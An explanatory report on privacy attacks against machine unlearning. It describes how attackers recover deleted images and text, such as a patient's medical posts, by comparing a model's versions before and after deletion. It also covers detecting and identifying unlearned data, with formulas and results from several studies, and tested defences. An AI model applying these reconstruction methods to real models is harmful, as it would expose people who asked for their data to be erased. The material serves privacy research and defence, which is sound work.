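Hu and colleagues tested three defences that alter the unlearned model before the developer uploads it: adding noise to the unlearning step, deleting the least important parameters, and training a little more on 100 additional images. They concluded that all three greatly reduce accuracy, but in their own results, extra training raised accuracy and still reached their threshold for a blurred image. A developer would need suitable extra data, though, and the gains in privacy were modest. The weakest settings of the three defences already scored between 0.43 and 0.45 on LPIPS, and the threshold was 0.5.

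WARP relies on the fact that different parameters can produce exactly the same outputs. In many common network designs, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out leaves the outputs unchanged. WARP applies random rescaling of this kind, so when the attacker subtracts one model's parameters from the other's, the result includes differences unrelated to the deleted record. A second version also searches for changes that shrink the forget set's gradients while barely affecting predictions on retained data.

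*UnlearnShield* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) protects the direction of the parameter change, which Hu and colleagues' attack tries to match. After unlearning, the method adjusts the parameters to turn the change away from its original direction. It limits the size of the adjustment and keeps the model's output on the deleted image nearly the same, so the provider still needs that image at this stage. Xue and colleagues tested the method on removing single images, which they consider the most vulnerable case. They measured success by SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

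*CRFU* defends against attackers who see only a model's outputs. The model must compress each input to little more than the information needed for the prediction, and *CRFU* removes the forget set's influence from that compressed form. A provider would have to train the model this way from the start.

| Defence | Effect on reconstruction | Cost | Tested against an attacker who knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
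| Noise, tested by Hu and colleagues | LPIPS of 0.49 | 7 per cent of the model's accuracy | No |
| Deleting 80 per cent of parameters, tested by Hu and colleagues | LPIPS of 0.48 | 17 per cent of the model's accuracy | No |
| Extra training, tested by Hu and colleagues | LPIPS of 0.50 | 100 more images; accuracy rose by 17 per cent | No |
| WARP, by Maheri and colleagues | Signal-to-noise ratio fell from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels | Negligible for rescaling; for the second version, up to 1.1 percentage points of accuracy and on average 27 per cent more computing time | Yes: partial recovery after mild rescaling, little gain after strong rescaling |
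| UnlearnShield, by Xue and colleagues | SSIM on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.75 to 0.29 | 0.5 percentage points of accuracy and 0.4 seconds | Yes: SSIM of 0.31 |
| *CRFU* | About 200 per cent better defence on handwritten digits, measured by reconstruction error | 1.5 per cent of accuracy and a special training method | Yes: the attacker can imitate both training and unlearning |

The tests with informed attackers don't rule out stronger attacks. In the WARP test, the attacker knew that the provider had rescaled the network, and tried to find the image and the scales together. An attacker could instead estimate the scales directly by comparing the weights around each neuron before and after unlearning. Unlearning itself usually changes the weights only slightly, so the attacker might be able to undo much of the rescaling this way.

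The informed attacker in the UnlearnShield test looked for an image that matched the altered parameter change. Another attacker could use the published method to model the alteration too, searching for an image and an alteration that together produce the observed change. UnlearnShield has no mathematical guarantee that this would fail.

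## Recovering deleted text from two versions of a language model

The attacks on images start with arbitrary pixels and improve them a little at a time. Text is harder because a language model takes *tokens* as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nothing lies halfway between "epilepsy" and "asthma". Trying every combination is also impossible. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta used in several of these experiments, has a list of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token sentence could be any of about $10^{90}$ sequences.

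An attacker reconstructing an image can first work out its category. If they know the picture shows a deer, they only have to find pixels that would produce the observed change when the correct answer is "deer". The text used to train a chatbot has no category. Each token is the correct answer for the tokens before it, so the attacker has to guess the input and the correct answer together. According to *TRACE* (2026), the image method often produces disjointed text when applied to a language model.

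### Language models that classify text

In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided the second problem by attacking models that do assign categories. They trained two language models, Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b, to judge from an online comment whether its writer was young or old, or had a low or high income. The comments came from simulated conversations between AI agents, so the models could not have seen them before.

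In their simplest attack, the attacker already has a complete comment and wants to know whether the provider deleted it. The attacker sends it to both versions of the model and concludes that it was deleted if a number such as the loss differs by more than a set threshold. In a test with 64 comments, the attacker made about 28 correct identifications for each mistake when the provider had retrained the model. The best result against an approximate method was about 22. But retraining was the easier target only when the attacker compared the ordinary loss. With another common score, the attack made only four or five correct identifications after retraining.

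A stronger attacker also knows the model's design, sees its raw scores for each category and has similar data to train shadow models on. This attacker identified more than 18 per cent of the comments with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. If a clinic had deleted ten records and the attacker tested 10,000 candidates, an attack this accurate would find about two of the ten and wrongly flag at most ten others.

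Du and colleagues also reconstructed comments that the attacker had never seen. Here the attacker has the parameters of both versions and knows which unlearning method the provider used. A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Unlike words, these numbers can change gradually, so the attacker can search as in the attack on images, adjusting random embeddings until the unlearning step they would cause points in the same direction as the real one. Limits on the size of the numbers keep them close to the embeddings of real tokens. The attacker then converts the adjusted embeddings back into text.

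The provider trained each model on 1,000 comments and then removed one. After gradient ascent, the attack recovered about 80 per cent of the deleted words from Pythia and about 40 per cent from OPT. It also recovered between 58 and 67 per cent of the pairs of neighbouring words from Pythia, but only 10 to 18 per cent from OPT, so the OPT reconstructions were mostly jumbled. Jumbled text could still harm the patient if it contained both their name and the word "epilepsy".

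The two possible categories made this search much easier than it would be for a chatbot.

### When the attacker knows how the text begins

An attacker who knows the first words of a deleted text can ask the original model to continue it. This method, ordinary extraction, works if the model has memorised the text well enough. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that comparing the original model with one retrained without the text improves the continuation. Their study, *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, appeared at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

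Suppose the attacker knows that the patient's post begins "Ten years ago my doctor told me I have". The original model gives "migraine" a probability of 0.40 as the next word and "epilepsy" 0.30, so ordinary extraction picks "migraine". After retraining without the post, the model gives "migraine" 0.45 and "epilepsy" 0.05. Removing the post hardly affected "migraine", a common continuation, but cut the probability of "epilepsy" to a sixth, so the deleted text probably said "epilepsy".

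The attack exaggerates this difference. At each position, it chooses the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\theta'}(v) + w\,\bigl(\log p_{\theta}(v) - \log p_{\theta'}(v)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the retrained one. Setting $w = 1$ gives the original model's own prediction, and a larger $w$ moves the choice further away from the retrained model. With $w = 2$, the formula ranks tokens by $p_\theta^2/p_{\theta'}$, which is 0.36 for "migraine" and 1.8 for "epilepsy". Dividing by a tiny probability could give a nonsensical token a high score, so the attack considers only tokens that the original model finds at least slightly plausible.

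Wu and colleagues *fine-tuned* two ready-made models, or trained them further, on a small collection of texts. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the ready-made models on the same collection without a randomly chosen tenth of it. The attacker received the first half of each deleted sentence, or the question for TOFU, and had to produce the rest. The table shows the percentage of deleted texts that the attacker completed exactly.

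| Data | Model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (news) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE (news) | LLaMA2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU (invented authors) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU (invented authors) | LLaMA2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP (biology papers) | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP (biology papers) | LLaMA2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

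The retrained model alone revealed almost nothing, so the retraining had worked. The difference between the last two columns is the harm done by the deletion. For Phi-1.5, access to the second model roughly doubled or tripled the number of texts recovered. For LLaMA2-7B on the news data, most of what the attacker could recover was already available from the original model.

To simulate a medical case, Wu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 1,000 clinical notes about invented people. Each note gave a name, date of birth, visit date, symptoms, examination, diagnosis and treatment plan. They fine-tuned a model on the notes, then retrained it without 100 of them. An attacker with limited knowledge of a patient, such as the name and dates, recovered 14 of the 100 deleted notes exactly from the original model and 21 by using both models, an increase of 50 per cent, or seven notes.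 They had trained the model for 11 passes through the notes, compared with two or three passes in the other tests, which gave it more opportunity to memorise them.

Approximate unlearning helped the attack less than retraining did. On TOFU, using both versions of Phi-1.5 raised exact recovery from 7.0 to only 7.3 per cent after gradient ascent, compared with 12.0 per cent after retraining. Gradient ascent damaged the model so much that it also performed badly on the retained data, and its outputs no longer showed what an undamaged model would have predicted without the deleted text.

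### Starting without any of the text

*TRACE* describes an attack that needs no part of the deleted text. The attacker has both sets of parameters and first looks at the embeddings, which the model stores in a table with one row for each token. When gradient ascent processes the patient's post, it normally changes only the rows for tokens in that post. The attacker calculates, for every token $v$,

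$$\Delta(v) = \lVert E_{\theta}(v) - E_{\theta'}(v) \rVert,$$

the distance between its row before and after unlearning, and keeps the tokens whose rows have moved. In one test with gradient ascent, this list contained every token of the deleted texts and no others.

The list reveals private information even before the attacker builds a sentence from it. If the provider had unlearned only the patient's six texts, the list would contain the pieces of the patient's name, the diagnosis and the drug. But if the provider had unlearned many people's texts at once, the list would mix their names and illnesses without showing which name went with which illness.

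To find the right order, the attack uses *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. It is $e^{L(x;\theta)}$, where $L$ is the loss used in gradient ascent. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Unlearning raises the perplexity of the deleted text, so the attacker looks for a text that the original model finds natural and the unlearned model finds surprising. The attack scores each candidate by

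$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\theta'}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(x)^{A}}.$$

Suppose the exponent $A$ is 2, and compare three candidates made from the tokens on the list:

| Candidate | Original perplexity | Unlearned perplexity | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's sentence | 3 | 17 | 14 | 1.6 |
| An ordinary sentence that the provider did not delete | 12 | 13 | 1 | 0.007 |
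| The same tokens in a meaningless order | 5,000 | 5,600 | 600 | 0.00002 |

The meaningless sequence has the largest gap, so the attack also has to reward fluency. The first few words of a real sentence can have high perplexity too, so $A$ starts low and rises as the candidate gets longer.

The attack builds candidate texts one token at a time, keeping the best at each step. If it kept only a few, they would soon all be versions of the same sentence, so it first keeps many different openings and then completes them in a narrower search.

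### Results with and without the perplexity gap

The main tests used models fine-tuned for five passes over either TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers or about 6,300 sentences from MUSE. The provider then removed eight randomly chosen texts with one of six approximate methods, and the researchers repeated this for ten batches, or 80 texts in all. For each method, they used the version of the unlearned model whose perplexities were closest to those of a retrained model, so the deletions tested were not unusually crude.

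After gradient ascent on LLaMA2-7B, the attack recovered 95 per cent of the TOFU texts in full. A baseline that used the same search but ranked candidates only by the original model's perplexity recovered 28.75 per cent. The baseline also started from the changed tokens, so the difference measures what the perplexity gap adds, not the whole advantage of having two models. Against gradient ascent, the full attack recovered 90 to 95 per cent of texts on the three largest models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On two smaller models, it recovered 68 and 79 per cent.

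Combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained texts gave little protection against the full attack, which still recovered 92.5 per cent from LLaMA2-7B. The baseline fell to 7.5 per cent.

These percentages count a text as recovered if all its words appear in the right order in one of the reconstructions, even if that reconstruction has extra words. They do not count false reconstructions. For six of the 32 news texts in one published batch, the closest reconstruction was about something else. Two of these six reconstructions contained claims about a political party's finances that appeared in none of the deleted texts. An attacker without the originals might believe such claims, and if the deleted texts were medical records, a false history could harm a patient as much as a true one.

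The attack also worked on some longer texts. With LLaMA2-7B, it scored more than twice as high as Wu and colleagues' method on biology passages of 512 tokens, even though only their method was given the first ten words.

### How much depends on the test conditions

The researchers varied several conditions. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is an approximate unlearning method that trains a model to treat the forget set as answers to avoid. TinyLlama is a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The last two columns give the percentage of texts recovered in full.

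| Change to the test | Model, data and method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 128 texts at once instead of 8 | LLaMA2-7B, TOFU, gradient ascent | 95.0 | 71.1 |
| Go through the training data four times instead of six | TinyLlama, MUSE, NPO | 83.8 | 51.3 |
| Give the attacker token probabilities instead of parameters | TinyLlama, MUSE, NPO | 76.3 | 55.0 |
| Compress the unlearned model to 4 bits per parameter | LLaMA2-7B, MUSE, NPO | 95.0 | 95.0 |
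| Retrain instead of using NPO | TinyLlama, MUSE, four passes | 51.3 | 5.0 |

Larger batches help protect the deleted text, but 128 texts is still a small batch, since a company that unlearned once a quarter might process thousands of requests together. A wider search also restored some of the attack's success, so part of the protection comes from the attacker's limited computing budget.

The number of training passes matters more for the patient. These experiments trained the models repeatedly on a few thousand texts shortly before the deletion. A commercial chatbot may be trained on a web page just once, among billions of others, and months of other training may follow. None of the three studies recovered a deleted page from a model trained that way. But the patient's post differs from a typical page because six texts contain the same facts and the chatbot has already repeated the diagnosis.

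Retraining almost stopped this attack, whereas Wu and colleagues recovered more after retraining than after approximate unlearning. Their attack needs an unlearned model that still predicts ordinary text well, which retraining provides. This attack instead relies on the deleted text becoming unusually surprising to the model, which approximate methods tend to cause because they push its probability down directly. *TRACE* gives no perplexity-only result for the retrained model, so some of the remaining 5 per cent may not result from the deletion.

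Approximate unlearning may also leave the embedding table unchanged, in which case the attacker would find no changed rows. A provider could freeze the table, or train only an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model. *TRACE* tests neither arrangement. In its closest test, the attacker had only probabilities and had to search the entire vocabulary, but still recovered 55 per cent of the texts. Wu and colleagues' method never uses the embedding table, and they also applied it to models fine-tuned with adapters. Freezing the table would therefore slow the search, but probably wouldn't prevent the attacker from recovering text.

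### Who could carry out these attacks

As with the earlier attacks, insiders may have both sets of parameters, and so may anyone who downloaded both versions of a published model. Participants in *federated learning* may also have them, because several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data, and each receives every new version. If one version differs from the last only because a hospital asked for a record to be unlearned, the other participants could compare the two versions and try to reconstruct the record.

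The weaker version of the attack needs only each token's probability from both models, which some providers offer to business customers. An attacker who saved these probabilities before the deletion could later use them with Wu and colleagues' method, but only for texts whose beginnings they had already used as prompts.

Anyone who has the original model could prompt it about the patient without waiting for a deletion. If they already have the patient's name and the start of the post, comparing the two models gives them a better guess at the rest. The comparison helps much more if they have never heard of the patient, because the change between the models separates a few deleted texts from everything else the model has learned, and the deletion request would then bring the patient to their attention.

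### Defences tested on text

Adding enough noise during retraining reduced what Wu and colleagues' attack could recover to roughly what the original model already revealed, but it left the retrained model barely better than it had been before fine-tuning. Adding unrelated text to the retraining data harmed the model's performance less but protected little, even with ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text.

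Noise was more useful against the attack that starts with no text, because the noise changes every row of the embedding table. At the highest noise level tested on TinyLlama, about 94 per cent of the tokens on the attacker's list were irrelevant, and the average share of each deleted text that the attack recovered in order fell from 88 to 41 per cent. The perplexity of the deleted texts in the unlearned model also fell, from 20.2 to 16.3, which indicates that the noise weakened the unlearning. Neither the noise nor the original model came with a formal differential privacy guarantee.

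Other changes to the update reduced recovery less. Discarding the smallest 99 per cent of the gradient's entries at each step reduced the share recovered only to 82 per cent, and it nearly prevented the model from forgetting. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on up to 500 retained texts added tokens to the attacker's list and partly reduced recovery. Much of the perplexity gap remained, so an attacker with more computing time could continue the search.

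Narrowing that gap can make it harder to prove that the provider has carried out a request. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes using a difference in the two models' probabilities as evidence of deletion, but acknowledges that an attacker can use the same difference to reconstruct the text. Its solution is to change the parameters more deeply and mask the effect from outside queries. Masking could protect the patient from customers who see only probabilities, but probably not from an engineer who has both sets of parameters.

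Retiring the original model would prevent most later comparisons between the two versions, but *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the unlearned model.

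## Signs of deletion visible in the unlearned model alone

Someone who never had access to the original model can sometimes tell that a provider deleted something from it. If the provider retrains without the patient's six texts, the new model responds to them as it does to any other texts it has never seen. An approximate method is meant to reproduce that result but can err in two directions. The model may assign the deleted texts a higher probability than other unseen texts, or a lower one. The second error, called *over-forgetting*, can expose the patient as clearly as the first.

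### Too familiar or too strange

Suppose an attacker has the patient's post and a similar post, never used for training, by another member of the support group. The attacker can also see the probability that a model gives each word. The table shows the average probability per word in three hypothetical unlearned models.

| Unlearned model | Similar post, never used | Patient's post, deleted | What the attacker can infer |
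|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot too little | 0.20 | 0.60 | The developer trained on the post |
| Matches a retrained model | 0.20 | 0.20 | Nothing |
| Forgot too much | 0.20 | 0.01 | Someone lowered the post's probability on purpose |

The last model reveals more than the first. It shows that the developer used the post and also that someone wanted it forgotten.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, measure both errors with a score called *PrivLeak*:

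$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The test measures how improbable a text is under a model, using only the text's least likely words. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted text is more improbable by this measure than a randomly chosen text the model was never trained on. For a retrained model the AUC is usually about 0.5, and an unlearned model with the same AUC as the retrained one gets a score of zero. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.1, the score is −0.8, which means that traces of the deleted texts remain. An AUC of 0.9 gives +0.8, which means over-forgetting.

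Lee and colleagues tested eight approximate methods for making models with 7 billion parameters forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most methods at least partly stopped the models from reciting the texts or answering questions about them, but only one avoided severe leakage as measured by PrivLeak. Small differences in PrivLeak mean little, however. *EvoMU* (2026), which uses the score to compare unlearning methods, warns that the underlying membership test can give quite different results on different random samples of the data.

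Some developers may want unlearning to leave a detectable trace. In *ForgetMark* (2026), a developer makes a model forget a few secret answers and can later identify copies of the model because they assign those answers unusually low probabilities.

### Why average scores understate the risk for some people

PrivLeak is an average over the forget set, which researchers usually choose at random. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) showed that averaging over a random set hides higher leakage for people whose details are rare in the training data.

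One unlearning study used a dataset of 535,703 emails from the energy company Enron. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while 484, the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. A random forget set of 1,000 emails has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of including the Allentown code, so a standard test would almost never measure how well a method forgets it.

Wei and colleagues therefore compared two versions of the same experiment. In one, they trained the model on a random set of emails and then made it unlearn them. In the other, the emails were identical except that every phone number had the rarest area code. Any difference in leakage had to come from the area code. They ran similar comparisons with rare email domains and rare years in legal judgments, and removed real records that contained the rarest details.

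The rare records leaked at least 20 per cent more in most combinations of six unlearning methods, three membership tests, three datasets and two language models. The pattern held across three tests, so it does not depend only on the unstable test behind PrivLeak in *MUSE*. The method that added random noise balanced privacy and performance better than gradient ascent or SCRUB did.

"Minority" in this study means any group that is rare in the training data, whether or not it is a demographic minority. The patient's post would probably be at greater risk if it named a rare form of epilepsy or a village that nobody else mentions. Wei and colleagues recommend testing each unlearning method on random, altered and naturally rare records, and judging it by its worst result.

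### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

An attacker without a copy of the patient's post can still look for general signs of unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell original models from unlearned ones by their answers, including answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten material.

Chen, Pal and colleagues used the unlearning methods NPO and *RMU* to make models forget hazardous knowledge from WMDP. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random pattern. The researchers then asked the original and unlearned versions questions, half from WMDP and half from a general-knowledge test. A language model converted each answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learned to tell from those numbers which version had written the answer.

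NPO was easy to detect because it damages a model's answers on all subjects. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, reports a detection accuracy of 99 to 100 per cent for Zephyr-7B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

RMU was harder to detect from text. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists the classifier's accuracy on general-knowledge questions as 54 per cent for Zephyr-7B, 79 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 77 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and 96 per cent for Yi-34B. Accuracy was generally above 90 per cent when the classifier had access to the models' internal activity just before they chose each word. RMU tended to be easier to detect in the larger models, which matters because commercial chatbots are larger still.

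To detect deletion from the unlearned model alone, an attacker must first train a classifier on labelled answers from both original and unlearned models. When the classifier was trained only on questions about the forgotten subject, its accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions fell to 52 per cent. Papernotes also reports that a classifier trained on LLaMA worked poorly on other models, so training on one model may not prepare an attacker for another.

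For the patient, the bigger limitation is that the classifier detects only that a model has unlearned something, which is no secret if the provider openly offers unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues also used statistics of a model's output to test whether a particular question belonged to the forget set, with an accuracy of over 70 per cent according to Papernotes. But the attacker must already have a question to test, and the forget set covered a whole field of knowledge. Removing one person's texts would probably leave a fainter trace.

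### Finding out what the provider removed

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested deletions as small as a single question and its answer. The attacker received five questions and had to say which one the model had unlearned. According to *FUMA*, an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 picked the right question only 22.5 per cent of the time when it read the model's answers, against 20 per cent for guessing. The unlearned models still gave plausible answers, so GPT-4 could learn almost nothing from the text about which question had been deleted.

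With access to the parameters, however, the attacker picked the right question 99 per cent of the time. The provider in this test had trained an adapter on that one question hundreds of times, which left the adapter unusually sensitive to it. The attacker could therefore identify the question by comparing the size of the gradient in the adapter with its size in the rest of the model. A similar attack without a shortlist found the right question among 2,878 in 90 per cent of cases. Gradient size alone identified only about 40 per cent of the questions in the five-question test, so a provider might gain some protection by merging the adapter into the model before publishing it.

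A model's replies can reveal much more when unlearning teaches it to refuse. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* tested three methods of this kind: NPO, *DPO*, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer, and *LUNAR*, which steers the model's internal activity towards states that produce "I don't know". The attacker sees only the replies and searches for people about whom the model refuses to answer questions unusually often.

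When the provider had removed information about one person, or about one pair of connected entities, the attack identified the target in every run. It then tried to work out which questions the model had learned to refuse:

| Method | Share of forgotten questions recovered | Share of recovered questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97 per cent | 59 per cent |
| NPO | 94 per cent | 53 per cent |
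| LUNAR | 78 per cent | 80 per cent |

A recovered question can reveal the secret even without its answer. If the chatbot discusses the patient's career and hobbies but refuses to say whether they take epilepsy medication, a recruiter may guess that they do. In one test, NPO removed every trace of the original answers, but the attack still recovered 96 per cent of the questions. A provider that checks only whether the answers are gone would miss this leak.

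The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew many questions that the model still answered. The forgotten names also appeared in those questions, and the candidate lists had 24 to 223 names. Finding an unknown patient among millions of people would be much harder, but a recruiter who already has the patient's name does not need to search.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". Willison (2024), summarising an investigation by the journalist Benj Edwards, listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The technology news site 404 Media found that just typing some of the names ended the conversation. Asking the chatbot to read the name "David Mayer" backwards had the same result.

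The error did not occur in the API, which suggests that OpenAI had added a filter to the consumer app and had not changed the model's parameters. As far as outsiders could tell, no unlearning was involved, but observers drew the same kind of inference as in the experiments on refusals.

Some of their inferences were well founded. Willison noted that many of the people on the list had complained about defamatory statements by ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, had objected in 2023 to false claims about him. The list was easy to interpret because these complaints were already public. If an unknown person's name had triggered the error, anyone who tried it could have guessed that this person had complained too.

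The guess can be wrong, because a filter on a common name can lead people to suspect someone who never made a request. Many people assumed that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had asked OpenAI to remove his name. ZME Science reports that he told the Guardian he had never contacted the company. ChatGPT would also readily discuss "David de Rothschild".

OpenAI confirmed only that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and declined to comment on whether an erasure request had played a part. The Independent reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* that the company soon fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but that the other names still triggered the error and OpenAI did not explain why.

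A provider could make such a filter less revealing by refusing the same private questions about everyone. The chatbot would then decline to discuss the health of the patient's neighbour as well as the patient's own.

### Proving deletion without revealing it

The patient may want evidence that the provider has unlearned their post. If that evidence is a visible change in how the model treats the post, other people may be able to see it too. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes "auditable unlearning", which aims to create a difference that the provider can measure but outsiders cannot.

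Their audit statistic compares the probabilities that the original model $\theta$ and the unlearned model $\theta'$ give to the same text. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \log p_{\theta'}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\bigr].$$

If the original model gives "epilepsy" a probability of 0.9 and the unlearned model gives it 0.009, that token contributes $\log 100$, or about 4.6, to the text's gap between the two models. A token in a retained text whose probability falls from 0.50 to 0.48 contributes only 0.04. A method is auditable if deleted texts reliably have larger gaps than retained ones.

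This is limited evidence. The provider computes the gap itself, so the patient has to trust the result, and the provider needs the patient's text to compute it. A large gap also shows only that the two models produce different results on the text, not that the text's influence is gone.

Tiwary and colleagues scored eleven unlearning methods on this statistic and three other criteria: how much the model forgot, how well it still answered questions about retained data, and whether an outsider could recognise the deleted authors from its replies. The outsider looked for refusals and repetitive text, and compared replies about deleted authors with replies about authors who were never in the data.

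No method met all four criteria on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter model. NPO, PDU and UNDIAL failed only on retained knowledge, while DPO failed only on leakage. A method can therefore be auditable without leaking much, though it may damage the model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PDU preserved much more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, but its leakage score fell from 1.0, the best possible, to 0.43.

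The proposed remedy has two stages. The first, *GapWiden*, further trains models whose gaps are too small, until the average gap is at least 6 on the forget set and close to zero on the retain set. A gap of 6 means that the typical probability of a token falls to about one four-hundredth of its original value. A retrained model would usually assign an ordinary sentence a much higher probability than that, so this stage deliberately causes more forgetting than retraining would. As expected, it made the deletion easier to detect from outside.

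The second stage, *GapVeil*, hides the change from users:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes the gap for the draft and sends the draft to the user if the gap is small.
3. If the gap is large, the original model tries again without the main words of the rejected draft, up to three times.
4. If no draft passes, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

The table shows the average scores of the eleven methods before and after the remedy. The TOFU results are for the 8-billion-parameter model, with a tenth of the authors to be unlearned. Higher scores are better throughout.

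| | TOFU, before | TOFU, after | MUSE news, before | MUSE news, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.575 | 0.887 |
| Retained knowledge | 0.631 | 0.955 | 0.569 | 0.380 |
| Resistance to leakage | 0.753 | 0.993 | 0.769 | 0.833 |
| Auditability | 0.944 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.993 |

Retained knowledge fell on the news data because the deleted and retained articles share many names and phrases, which led the system to reject correct answers. It could also reject correct answers about other members of the patient's support group, whose posts use much of the same vocabulary.

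The leakage scores also understate the leakage, because they count any attack that does no better than guessing as harmless. If an attack is wrong more often than right, an attacker can reverse its conclusions. When Tiwary and colleagues allowed for this in a separate test, the attacker's AUC was still between 0.61 and 0.65 after the remedy, compared with 0.60 to 0.87 before it.

The more basic problem is that the original model stays in service. It generates every answer, and the unlearned model only helps decide which answers to block, so the patient's data still influences the model that users talk to. The provider also has to keep both versions available, which is what an intruder needs for the attacks that compare them. For the same reason, Tiwary and colleagues warn against using the method for models that anyone can download.

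GapVeil can also replace a true statement with a false one. When asked about an award won by one of TOFU's invented authors, the original model named the "Tolstoy Literary Award", and the model unlearned with DPO declined to answer. With GapVeil, the reply named a different award that was not in the data. If the chatbot hid the patient's deleted data in this way, it might say they had a different illness, and the patient could then complain of a false statement about them, as Hood did.

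## What a deletion reveals about people whose data stays

Suppose the office publishes its median salary instead of its average. Five people work there, earning 30,000, 41,000, 50,000, 62,000 and 80,000 euros, so the median is 50,000. The highest earner asks the office to leave their salary out. Four salaries remain, and the office publishes the lower of the two in the middle, 41,000, which is the exact salary of a colleague who made no request.

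Cohen and colleagues introduce this risk with the median, but they concede that the example is debatable, because an exact median reveals somebody's salary even if nobody leaves. A critic could blame the choice of statistic rather than the deletion. They therefore constructed a task that a system can perform once with strong differential privacy, but in which a series of deletions exposes nearly everyone.

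### Rebuilding a dataset through deletion requests

In this task, some of $n$ numbered people have a record in the dataset, which also contains blank records that hold no information about anyone. A fixed list of $n$ counting questions, such as "How many of persons 2, 5 and 9 have a record?", is divided into batches of $t$. The system must give approximate answers to one batch, and the number of blank records determines which one. Neighbouring batches correspond to blank counts $3k$ apart, so a rough count of the blanks is enough to identify the batch.

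A system can do this once without exposing anyone, by adding noise to the count of blanks and to each answer. The noise needed to hide one person across $t$ answers grows as $\sqrt{t}$. If the batches are small compared with $n$, this noise is much less than $\sqrt{n}$, and the answers remain useful.

Now suppose an attacker controls all the blank records:

1. The system publishes its answers to the last batch on the list.
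2. The attacker asks for the deletion of $3k$ blanks.
3. The system publishes what it would have published if those blanks had never existed, which means answering the next batch down.
4. The attacker repeats this until they have noisy answers to all $n$ questions.
5. A known method combines the answers and recovers almost every record, unless the typical error is about as large as $\sqrt{n}$.

Only step 3 depends on the system imitating retraining. A system that ignored the deletion requests would keep answering the last batch, and the attacker would learn nothing more. Approximate unlearning does not prevent the attack, because the proof covers any system whose answers stay accurate for the remaining data.

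With a million questions, batches of 1,000 and 30 blanks per step, the attacker would need 30,000 blanks. Cohen and colleagues call the number very small because it can grow as slowly as one likes while the dataset grows. They do not mean that a handful of requests would expose any particular dataset.

### How closely the task resembles a real model

The theorem shows by counterexample that exact unlearning alone guarantees no protection to the people whose data stays. The model in the counterexample determines what to reveal by counting blank records, which no chatbot does, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary models leak their datasets this way. The attack also needs a new release after every step. The example needs 1,000 releases, which would take 250 years if the provider updated its model once a quarter.

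Cohen and colleagues also describe a leak in *k-means clustering*, a common method of grouping data. Suppose a program divides six salaries into two groups. It starts with the lowest and highest salaries as centers and assigns each salary to the nearer center. It then replaces each center with its group's average and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

| | Lower group | Higher group | Published averages |
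|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 20,000, 24,000, 52,000 | 67,000, 73,000, 88,000 | 32,000 and 76,000 |
| After the deletion | 20,000, 24,000 | 52,000, 67,000, 73,000 | 22,000 and 64,000 |

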